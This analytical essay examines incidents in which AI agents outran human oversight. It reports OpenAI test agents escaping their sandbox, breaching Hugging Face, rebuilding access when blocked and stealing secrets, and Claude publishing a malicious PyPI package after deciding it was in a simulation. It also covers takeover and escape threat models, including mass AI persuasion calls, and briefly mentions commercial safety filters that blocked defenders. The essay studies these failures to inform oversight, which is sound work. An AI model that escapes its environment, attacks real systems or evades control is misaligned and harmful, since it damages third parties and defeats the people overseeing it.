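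The agents organised themselves, though nobody had planned for it. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and the recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. The agents also adopted signals such as HOLD and STOP to avoid interfering with one another. Less than three days after the first message, some 700 agents were working on the same attack. People can organise quickly too, but these agents were all already running, and each one that joined could read what the others had learned.

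According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent first obtained internal settings from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and an agent ran its first command there at 16:07. In under 13 hours, agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of the company's technical report. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that whenever defenders closed one route, the agent rebuilt its access by another.

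A team of people working in shifts could probably have matched the agents' pace. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to about 17,600 actions in five days. The busiest day, 11 July, had 7,677, or an average of one every 11 seconds. The agents had other advantages, since they could try many approaches at once and work through the weekend.

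The weekend probably slowed the defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. The company used one language model to help pick out signs of the intrusion from routine activity, and others to reconstruct the attack from the logs in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models for the reconstruction, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it had to switch to an openly available model on its own machines.

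Requiring approval for code changes also limited the damage. On 13 July, agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code. The proposal triggered some automatic tests, but nobody merged the change into the code, so it never reached the company's products.

### Identifying the agents

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

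At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity on the company's research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, took control of an underlying machine, and created an administrator account. One agent completed its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

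This is the clearest example in the incident of agents acting faster than people who were already responding. The alert had arrived, but the agents got much further while staff worked out what it meant. Knight Capital's staff had the same problem when their system kept trading while they searched for a fault.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The agents had been sharing what they found on the message board, while each company had held only part of the evidence.

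Stopping every copy took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, but they found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert had reached its staff two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue.

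Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how the case differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. One difference is that Morris knew what he had released, while OpenAI took twelve days after the agents escaped on 8 July to connect them with the attack.

The amount of material also slowed the investigation afterwards. At half a minute each, the 70,000 messages and files would take one person about 580 hours to read. METR's team also had about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' work, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it called "often-unreliable". According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

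### A harmful package that was online for an hour

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its review on 23 July and eventually covered 141,006 test runs. By 24 July, it had found six runs in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

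The tests asked Claude to break into fictional companies. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that provided the test environment. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

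PyPI's own security software removed the package. Nobody at Anthropic or its partner noticed anything during that hour, and noticing it later that afternoon would have been too late to protect those 15 systems. The package therefore reached them before anyone responded, but its automatic removal limited the spread.

Claude was slow to reach that point. It needed an e-mail address to open a PyPI account and a phone number to open an e-mail account, and it tried several ways to get a number before it found an e-mail provider that didn't ask for one. Anyone monitoring the run would have had time to see where it was heading. Early in the run, Claude had written that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, and then concluded that it was in a simulation.

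In a different incident, an unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped by itself once it concluded that the target was real. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system and carried on. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions because the three incidents were not a controlled comparison. But no person intervened in any of these runs, so the harm depended heavily on whether the model stopped.

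Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it started the review. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

### Medicare and the unread e-mail

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed the site between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from nearly 100 pages of government messages that Australia released on 23 November.

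OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it.

The e-mail arrived at 2:42 a.m. in a mailbox that staff checked once a day for security tips from the public. They opened it 35 and a half hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and on Monday began testing whether the weakness was real. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, the agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for national cybersecurity, on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the e-mail arrived.

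OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It also told an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", as Information Age reports in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

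The government's systems had also failed to notice the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the official investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The long delay therefore did little harm this time, but if the agent had taken patients' records, those patients would have gone almost three months without knowing.

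### Which delays did speed cause?

The table covers the Hugging Face attack twice, because the victim and the company running the agents responded separately.

| Incident | Start | Detection | Containment | Disclosure | Main reasons for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | Not published | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | 13 November 2025 | Disguised tasks |
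| Attack on Hugging Face, response by Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | About 13 July | 13 July | 16 July | Weekend alerting, speed of the agents |
| Same attack, response by OpenAI | 8 July 2026 (agents reach the internet) | 19 July, linked to the attack on 20 July | From 19 July | 21 July | Warnings not acted on, weak monitoring, slow attribution |
| Anthropic's tests, including the package | April 2026 (earliest incidents) | 23–24 July | Package removed after about an hour, all cyber tests stopped 23 July | 27 July to victims, 30 July to the public | No thorough review of test records |
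| Medicare statistics site | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | No lasting access found | 10 September to the agency, 24 September to the public | Weak monitoring, then slow notification |

We can separate speed from the other causes by imagining that the agents had worked ten times more slowly and nothing else had changed. In the Medicare case, about an hour of activity would have become ten hours. OpenAI would still have taken up to 55 days to find it and waited weeks to send the e-mail. Anthropic would still have found its incidents in July, because it only looked for them after OpenAI's announcement.

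Slowing the agents to a tenth of their speed would have made a large difference at both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Inside Hugging Face, the advance that took them less than 13 hours would have taken about five days, but the company cut off their access within about two days. At OpenAI on 19 July, agents had read the stored secrets two hours and forty minutes after the alert. At the slower speed, this would have taken more than a day, but responders began stopping the runs after five and a half hours.

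It is less clear whether speed helped the agents during the eleven days between their escape and OpenAI's alert. Slower agents would have taken longer to reach Hugging Face, but also longer to do whatever set off the alert. Heavy activity crashed OpenAI's server in July and helped expose the espionage campaign in 2025, so a slower intruder might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The delays of weeks or months, then, had ordinary causes. Speed mattered over a few hours or days, mostly once an attack was under way. In the Medicare case, an intruder working at human pace would probably also have escaped notice, since neither OpenAI nor the Australian government detected the access when it happened.

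Agents work so fast that they produce far more activity than people can read, so monitoring them has to be automated. At ten minutes each, reading the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed would take one person nearly twelve years of full-time work. Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting to look, presumably with a good deal of automation, and a similar review would have been possible in April or May. The volume of activity therefore doesn't explain why the companies didn't use automatic monitoring sooner.

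The agents' speed also doesn't explain most of the time between finding an incident and telling the victims. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare access. OpenAI had far more runs to review, and an outsider can't tell how much of its delay came from thoroughness and how much from reluctance. But it could have sent a short warning in August and the details later.

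### Finding flaws and fixing them

Speed may matter more in the race between finding software flaws and repairing them. In the example from the espionage campaign, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, far less time than people usually need to write and install a patch.

OpenAI's shared server allows a rare comparison of how fast agents and people acted on the same software. Agents first exploited a previously unknown flaw to become administrators on 26 June. OpenAI's staff discovered this on 5 July and had a repaired server online early on 6 July. Staff made the repair quickly, but agents found another way to the internet less than 47 hours after the repaired server started, and only about a day after the cyber evaluations had resumed.

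Agents began exploiting another unknown flaw in the same product on 9 July, and one more on 13 July. By OpenAI's account, they apparently exploited four in 17 days, or roughly one every five or six days. If owners still took 16 days to install a patch, as most did with Code Red, agents would have found about three more flaws before most owners had fixed the first.

This comparison can't support a general estimate, because OpenAI was running unusually many capable agents with reduced safeguards, and many of them had impossible tasks that gave them reason to attack the server. A product may also have very few flaws left once the few easy ones are found. Some organisations now install patches within a day.

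Agents sometimes exploited flaws that were already public. On 19 July, they took over the underlying machine at OpenAI by adapting an existing method for exploiting a recently published flaw. Administrators could have learned about the flaw from the same public notice. An AI agent can turn a notice into an attack within hours, which leaves administrators less time to install the repair.

Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws. OpenAI reported the server's flaws to JFrog, which makes the software, and worked with it to test the repairs. OpenAI has since used its own models to search its research systems for other weaknesses. This helps most when the defender finds the flaw first and can repair it directly. Otherwise someone has to tell the owner, persuade them that the problem is real and wait for the repair. The agent in Australia needed about an hour to find and use a weakness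 in the Medicare site, while Services Australia began checking for it four days after OpenAI had described it by e-mail.

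## Why do people hand decisions to systems too fast to supervise?

One response to these incidents is to have a person approve each step before it happens, an arrangement usually called a *human in the loop*. It works well with slow machines, and the attackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign used it for their most serious steps. But the faster a machine is, the more it is slowed by waiting for approval, and anyone who insists on approval may lose to a rival who doesn't.

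### What approval costs

Suppose an agent spends 60 minutes on a task and a person then spends 5 minutes checking the result. The check takes up 8 per cent of the total time. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the check takes up 45 per cent, and if it becomes a hundred times faster, 89 per cent. The person works as quickly and as well as before, but the agent could now do eight more tasks during each check. A firm that keeps the check can't finish a task in under five minutes, however fast the agent gets.

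The firm can hire more checkers, check only some of the work, or check all of it less carefully. It can also let the agent act by itself while a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong, which engineers call a *human on the loop*. The agent no longer has to wait, but the person is then like Wiener's driver, who has working brakes but sees the wall too late. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, lists this as one way that groups of AI agents can fail. The amount to watch overwhelms the overseers before anyone can intervene.

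Some machines have to act before a person could approve the action. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, gives the example of active protection systems, which detect anti-tank rockets flying towards a vehicle and try to shoot them down. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 250 metres a second arrives in 0.4 seconds, which is enough time for a person to press a button but not to judge whether to press it. The crew can therefore only decide beforehand whether to switch the system on.

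### The competitive trap

Most firms are not under fire and could wait five minutes for human approval, but competition may still push them to remove it. Suppose two firms share a market worth $10 million a year in profit. If both keep human approval, or both remove it, they are equally fast and each earns $5 million. If only one removes it, customers move to that faster firm, which earns $8 million and leaves $2 million for the other. A firm that removes approval also loses an average of $2 million a year to accidents that a person would have prevented. The table shows each firm's profit after these losses, in millions of dollars, with firm A's first and firm B's second.

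| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| **A removes approval** | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

Firm A earns $1 million more by removing approval, whatever Firm B does. It gets $6 million instead of $5 million if B keeps approval, and $3 million instead of $2 million if B removes it. B faces the same choice, so both remove approval and each earns $3 million, although each would have earned $5 million if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A manager who understood the whole table would still remove approval.

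More generally, let *g* be the profit that a faster firm takes from a slower one (here 3) and *c* the cost of the extra accidents (here 2). Removing approval pays whenever

*g > c*

If both firms remove human approval, each loses *c* in accident costs and gains nothing, because neither is faster than the other. If accidents cost a firm more than speed earns it, the firm will keep approval out of self-interest. But a firm counts only the damage it has to pay for. If its accidents do $20 million of damage and $18 million of that falls on customers and bystanders, *c* is still only $2 million, and the firm will still remove approval.

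Two firms that compete for years might avoid the trap if each threatened to stop requiring human approval as soon as the other did. This would work only if each knew what the other was doing, and an outsider can hardly tell whether a manager read a decision before approving it. Both firms would gain from a rule that slowed them equally, but neither can impose one.

### Races lasting millionths of a second

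Trading shows how far competition for speed can go once people no longer make each decision. When the price of an S&P 500 future changes in Chicago, the prices of closely related investments elsewhere should change too. For a moment, some offers still stand at the old price, and other traders rush to accept them before the traders who made them can cancel. Everyone can see the Chicago price change, so winning depends almost entirely on speed.

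*Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so nobody can tell from them who lost a race or be sure that one happened. The study therefore used every message between traders and the exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

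There were an average of 537 races a day in the shares of each of the hundred largest companies, or about one a minute. The winner's most common lead over the first loser was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person's reaction time is at least 25,000 times as long. The races were so close that about 4 per cent of winning messages arrived after the first loser's, and won only because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

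An average race was worth only about £2, but races accounted for about a fifth of trading in these shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races add about £5 to the cost of every £100,000 traded, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. To win races, firms pay for microwave links, undersea cables and space next to the exchanges, in what the researchers call "a socially-wasteful arms race for speed". When one firm gains a microsecond and its rivals catch up, their relative positions are the same as before, but their costs are higher.

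The same paper notes that electronic markets have, on the whole, made trading cheaper than it was on trading floors. The races are evidence that firms will keep paying for speed even when the gains are too small for a person to notice. They are weaker evidence that competition makes firms careless, because a firm can trade very fast and still set sensible limits on its software, though Knight Capital did not.

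### Flash war

The pressure to be fast may be stronger in war than in business, because the slower side can lose far more. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, described the danger of a "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018). Suppose two hostile countries have autonomous weapons close to each other. One system mistakes a movement for an attack and fires. The other side's system fires back, and each response sets off another before a commander on either side has understood the first. The comparison is with the flash crash of 2010, but no one has the authority to pause two armies the way an exchange could pause futures trading for five seconds.

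In his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, examined how autonomous weapons might affect arms races, deterrence and escalation. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* explains that he focused on the possibility that these weapons may act faster and that people may have less control over the weapons' choices. Fighting at machine speed can bring victory sooner, but NTI's *Risky Business* reports his warning that it can also bring defeat sooner.

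A country that expects to lose a war quickly may fear that it won't have time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) explains that this fear could lead it to plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, or to give commanders advance authority to launch. People may therefore hand over the decision years before any fast war begins.

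The Soviet Union seems to have done something similar during the Cold War. By most accounts, its Perimeter system would transfer launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and received no response from the General Staff. Experts disagree about how the system worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

Horowitz argues that countries are less likely to take such risks if they trust their second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack). The arithmetic of the trap supports this argument. A country whose submarines could retaliate a week later gains little from deciding within seconds, so *g* is small.

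Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that armed forces will automate recklessly. They test their systems rigorously because they want weapons that work, and leaders usually want to keep control over whether a conflict escalates. Software that detected a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. Much of a war also moves only as fast as ships and fuel trucks, however fast the software is. A flash war is most plausible in cyberspace or where armed systems already face each other at close range.

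### Testing escalation in wargames

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute that often works for the US government, included a wargame set in a future East Asia. China was the dominant power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. All four had AI and autonomous weapons. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

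In the game described in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation article, China followed its AI's advice and blockaded a single Japanese port with a single destroyer, which bewildered the American side. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, which sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths of the game. China attacked their fleets with missiles, the fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had gone on.

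RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in the game, but the list of moves supports other explanations at least as well. The American side could not understand what China's AI was trying to achieve, and China attacked uncrewed ships and aircraft that it may have seen as low-risk targets because nobody would die. Japan and the United States sank the submarine only after deciding that China's behaviour was unacceptable, so the sinking doesn't look like an automatic reaction.

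The game did produce something like the competitive trap. Japan and the United States mostly let people decide, while China left many decisions to machines. Leaving decisions to people made escalation less likely but also gave China the initiative.

RAND describes the study as exploratory. A different group of players might have made different choices, and the researchers did not run the same scenario with slower machines, so one game can't show how much difference speed made.

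According to *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, claims about flash wars had rested on scenarios and illustrative games that nobody had designed as tests. In early 2023, CSIS ran a more controlled experiment, taking 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience through an invented crisis between two nuclear powers. It randomly assigned them to two groups, only one of which knew how advanced the rival's AI was. The rival followed a fixed script and became more aggressive each round.

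In the first round, both groups chose similar mixes of diplomatic, economic, informational and military responses, with no statistically significant difference. This result counts against the idea that uncertainty about a rival's AI makes leaders more aggressive. It is weak evidence about speed, because people made all the players' choices and no machine acted on its own. With only 29 players, the test could also have missed a small or moderate effect.

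*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a newer game in which AI systems played two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. It concludes that nobody yet knows what causes AI systems to escalate.

### The false alarm of 1983 and the Patriot deaths

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on a screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). The early-warning system was reporting an American nuclear attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that the screen showed only five missiles, while he expected a real first strike to involve far more. He also knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the attack. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

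Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have recognised the false alarm without him. But a missile from the United States takes about half an hour to reach Russia, so they would have had little time. A program that forwarded every alarm would have forwarded this one. Petrov did better because he knew something about how a war would start that wasn't in the satellite data, and he had a few minutes to think.

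Twenty years later, the crews of America's Patriot air defence batteries also had the authority to overrule their machines. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

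The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile defense system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks the system was meant to stop. But in Iraq, where there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft, trusting the software led to deaths.

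Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for errors *automation bias*. Horowitz fears that it could make someone in Petrov's position less likely to doubt the alarm in the future. Speed makes the problem worse because people in a hurry rely more on quick impressions than on careful reasoning. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was formally in control, but it had about a minute to decide and little independent information to check the screen against.

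### Promises of human control

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on using them. Britain and France issued a similar statement with the United States that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz lists these four countries, but not Russia, as having made such commitments.

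These are policy statements that a later government can change and that other countries can do little to check. They also cover less than they seem to, because a president with ten minutes to respond to a warning processed by software is in the loop but may be no better placed than the Patriot crews. The American wording is stronger than a promise about the final decision, because "informing" also covers the warnings and analysis that reach the president.

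The rules for other weapons are looser. A Pentagon directive, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. New autonomous weapons generally need a special review by senior officials, but supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attack, where a person would be too slow, are exempt.

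About sixty countries have endorsed a non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Diplomats have discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but no treaty specifically limiting them is in force.

### Code review when output doubles

Office work rarely has one-minute deadlines, so people should find it easier to keep approving each step there. Software companies have long had a procedure for this. A programmer submits each change as a *pull request*, and a colleague usually reviews it before anyone merges it into the shared code.

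In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90 per cent of them. Because more developers were also submitting pull requests, the total more than tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

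Human review became the bottleneck, and the company mostly worked around it. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

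Because the total number of changes had tripled, people were reviewing about 2.4 times as many as in early 2025. But the number that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold, if the 89 per cent figure applied to the same starting period.

Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Either automated review was good enough, or the drop in quality will take longer to appear.

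The researchers also can't say exactly how much of the doubling came from AI, because developers chose when to adopt it and how much to use it. Their main estimate, which removes changes that affected everyone in the same month, is a rise of about 46 per cent.

This handover did not require competition from a rival firm. The company had a public target for merged changes, and a change counted whether or not anyone had read it. In terms of the trap, managers could see *g* every month, while *c* was uncertain and mostly in the future.

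Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The evidence is clearer for "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents at once. People reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024 but less than 30 per cent later.

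*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79 per cent of the merged changes people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Developers with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

Software is also easy to check automatically, because a program can test another program and often find errors at once. Reid and colleagues point out that in law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the output. A law firm whose agents doubled its output would find it harder to replace its reviewers with automated checks, so it would have to slow the agents down or accept work that nobody had properly checked.

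### Many handovers at once

A company that has removed human review can bring it back if it accepts slower output. This may be harder once its suppliers, customers and competitors have also removed it. Critch, who proposed the ten-million-to-one ratio, told a story about this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021).

In Critch's story, companies buy software that recommends business decisions, and managers gradually let it run their departments. The most automated companies respond faster and negotiate more deals, so they outcompete the rest. They begin to trade mainly with one another, forming what Critch calls the "production web". Their business becomes too fast and complicated for directors or regulators to follow. People eventually realise that the web is using up resources they need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water, but by then they depend on it and cannot shut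 it down.

A company that slowed down to protect people would lose business to others, so the outcome does not depend much on what any one company wants. This scenario also does not involve any single machine planning to take over.

A weakness of this story is that companies need customers, and shareholders could vote to replace managers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, tries to explain why these controls might fail. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people, for example as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of this work, people lose the influence they had from being able to withhold it. They would still have votes and property rights, but these depend on institutions that would have less reason to respect them.

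Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses could reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of a country's income could influence its laws, and those laws could make it easier to replace more people. An opinion piece in NDTV Profit also warns that people may give up control because delegating makes economic sense.

These are arguments about a possible future, and neither work offers a measured case of a whole society losing control in this way. A state that depends little on its people's work can still treat them well, as Norway does with its oil income, though Norway was an established democracy before it found oil. Speed also matters less here than in a flash war. It gives automated companies an advantage and makes them hard for people to follow, but the handover could take decades, leaving people time to object.

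### A century of change in a decade

People would have less time to make decisions if technological progress sped up. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. The amount of research that AI systems can do is growing much faster than the number of human researchers, so once AI can do most research tasks, total research effort could rise very quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine everything invented and discovered in the past hundred years arriving in ten, while people and institutions still make decisions at their usual pace.

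If events moved ten times as fast, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to about 31 hours. Legislators who took as long as the EU did over its AI Act would fall behind by more than fifty years of change at the old pace. AI might help governments analyse problems and draft laws, but voters, courts and parliaments would still need time to agree.

The history of productivity growth gives some reason to doubt that AI will speed up change. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, calculated in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970, and by only about 1.6 per cent from 1970 to 2014. The second period included the personal computer and the internet. AI could be similarly important, changing a great deal without making change itself any faster. The counterargument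 is that computers still needed people to do the research, and its strength depends on how much of that work AI can take over.

New technology also takes time to spread. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but electricity still drove less than 5 per cent of American factory machinery in 1899, according to the economic historian Paul David. Owners had to rearrange whole buildings to get the full benefit. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, because organisations change slowly and are especially cautious where mistakes can kill.

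Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied partly supports this. The company set no limit on spending on AI tools, yet its output barely changed when the target was announced and took ten months to double. AI brought no statistically significant gain in its older code, and most companies have more old code and smaller budgets.

Slow adoption does more to ease concerns about rapid change than concerns about systems that act too fast to supervise. Electronic trading took decades to replace trading floors, and regulators had years to study it, but nobody could intervene within the half second in which the E-mini fell furthest. Oversight can also change sooner than output. At the company He and colleagues describe, automated review covered more pull requests than human review within a few months of the announcement, well before output had doubled.

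## Can a fast system of modest ability cause a catastrophe?

Even simple software can act faster than its supervisors can respond, as Knight Capital's order program did. In the boldest version of the argument from speed, a system no more capable than a competent person could cause a catastrophe for humanity because it would finish before anyone could stop it. Whether this is plausible depends on the kind of catastrophe.

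### Accidents, cascades and takeovers

Fast software can cause a costly accident without much ability, but only if it has access to something valuable, its instructions are wrong, and no automatic limit stops it. Knight's trading system met all three conditions.

For cascading failures to cause a catastrophe, the damage has to spread from one system to others and outlast people's attempts to repair it. The blackout of 14 August 2003 shows how this can begin. Several power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down. The local utility's alarm software had failed nearly two hours before the grid collapsed, so its operators didn't know how serious the problem was. Protective relays, simple devices that disconnect a line when measurements suggest a fault, then cut off one line after another, and each disconnection pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Within about seven minutes, some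 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

The relays were fast and had no intelligence, but the blackout also depended on a grid in which each failure put more strain on the neighbouring lines. The disaster was recoverable partly because the relays had protected the equipment, so crews could restart it. Most people had electricity again within two days.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between failures that spread from one system to another and common-cause failures, in which many systems break together because they share a weakness. The faulty CrowdStrike update caused a failure of the second kind. Copies of one AI model could also fail together because of a shared weakness, even if none of them affected the others. The two kinds can also combine. For instance, a power cut may disable the communications that repair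 crews need to end it.

In a deliberate seizure of control, an AI system takes over things that people depend on and keeps them despite resistance. A relay or a worm can't do this, because it has no aims and doesn't adapt to its opponents. Sienicki and Sienicki list five properties that help a system act on this scale: capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence over time, and strategic competence, which is the ability to anticipate others' responses and adjust plans to them. They don't claim that every disaster requires all five, since a single action can have lasting effects. They also argue that a system can become highly consequential without surpassing people in every field.

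Speed can make up for a lack of some of these properties. An agent that does a week's work in an hour needs less persistence, because it has to go unnoticed for only that hour. It can also try more ways of getting access. Strategic competence is harder to replace, because thinking faster may not give an agent insights beyond its ability. Vinge raised this problem by asking whether a sped-up dog would ever reach a human insight.

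### Thousands of conversations at once

One argument that a fast system of modest ability could cause a catastrophe is that simple programs have already spread widely. The Slammer worm couldn't plan or learn, yet it infected most of the world's vulnerable computers within ten minutes. A modest system that could also hold a conversation would have many more ways to act.

A reader of Critch's post suggested that the software could talk to thousands of people at once, using a different pretext for each call so that it would take a while for anyone to realise the calls were connected. If a call lasts ten minutes, 1,000 copies can hold 144,000 conversations a day. Even if only one person in a thousand agrees to help, the system gains 144 helpers a day. A human organiser could hire 1,000 callers, but they would need sleep and wages, and some of them would probably tell someone what they were doing.

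The copies may need to be no more persuasive than humans if they can talk to far more people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content at influencing people.

A fast system can also think at length between a person's sentences. In a two-second pause, a system running at 750 tokens per second can produce about 1,100 words of reasoning, which a person would need more than seven minutes to say aloud. The system could compare several replies and check a fact, and the person would notice only a prompt answer. This makes speed hard to separate from ability, because a negotiator with time to think before every reply would do better than the same negotiator in a hurry.

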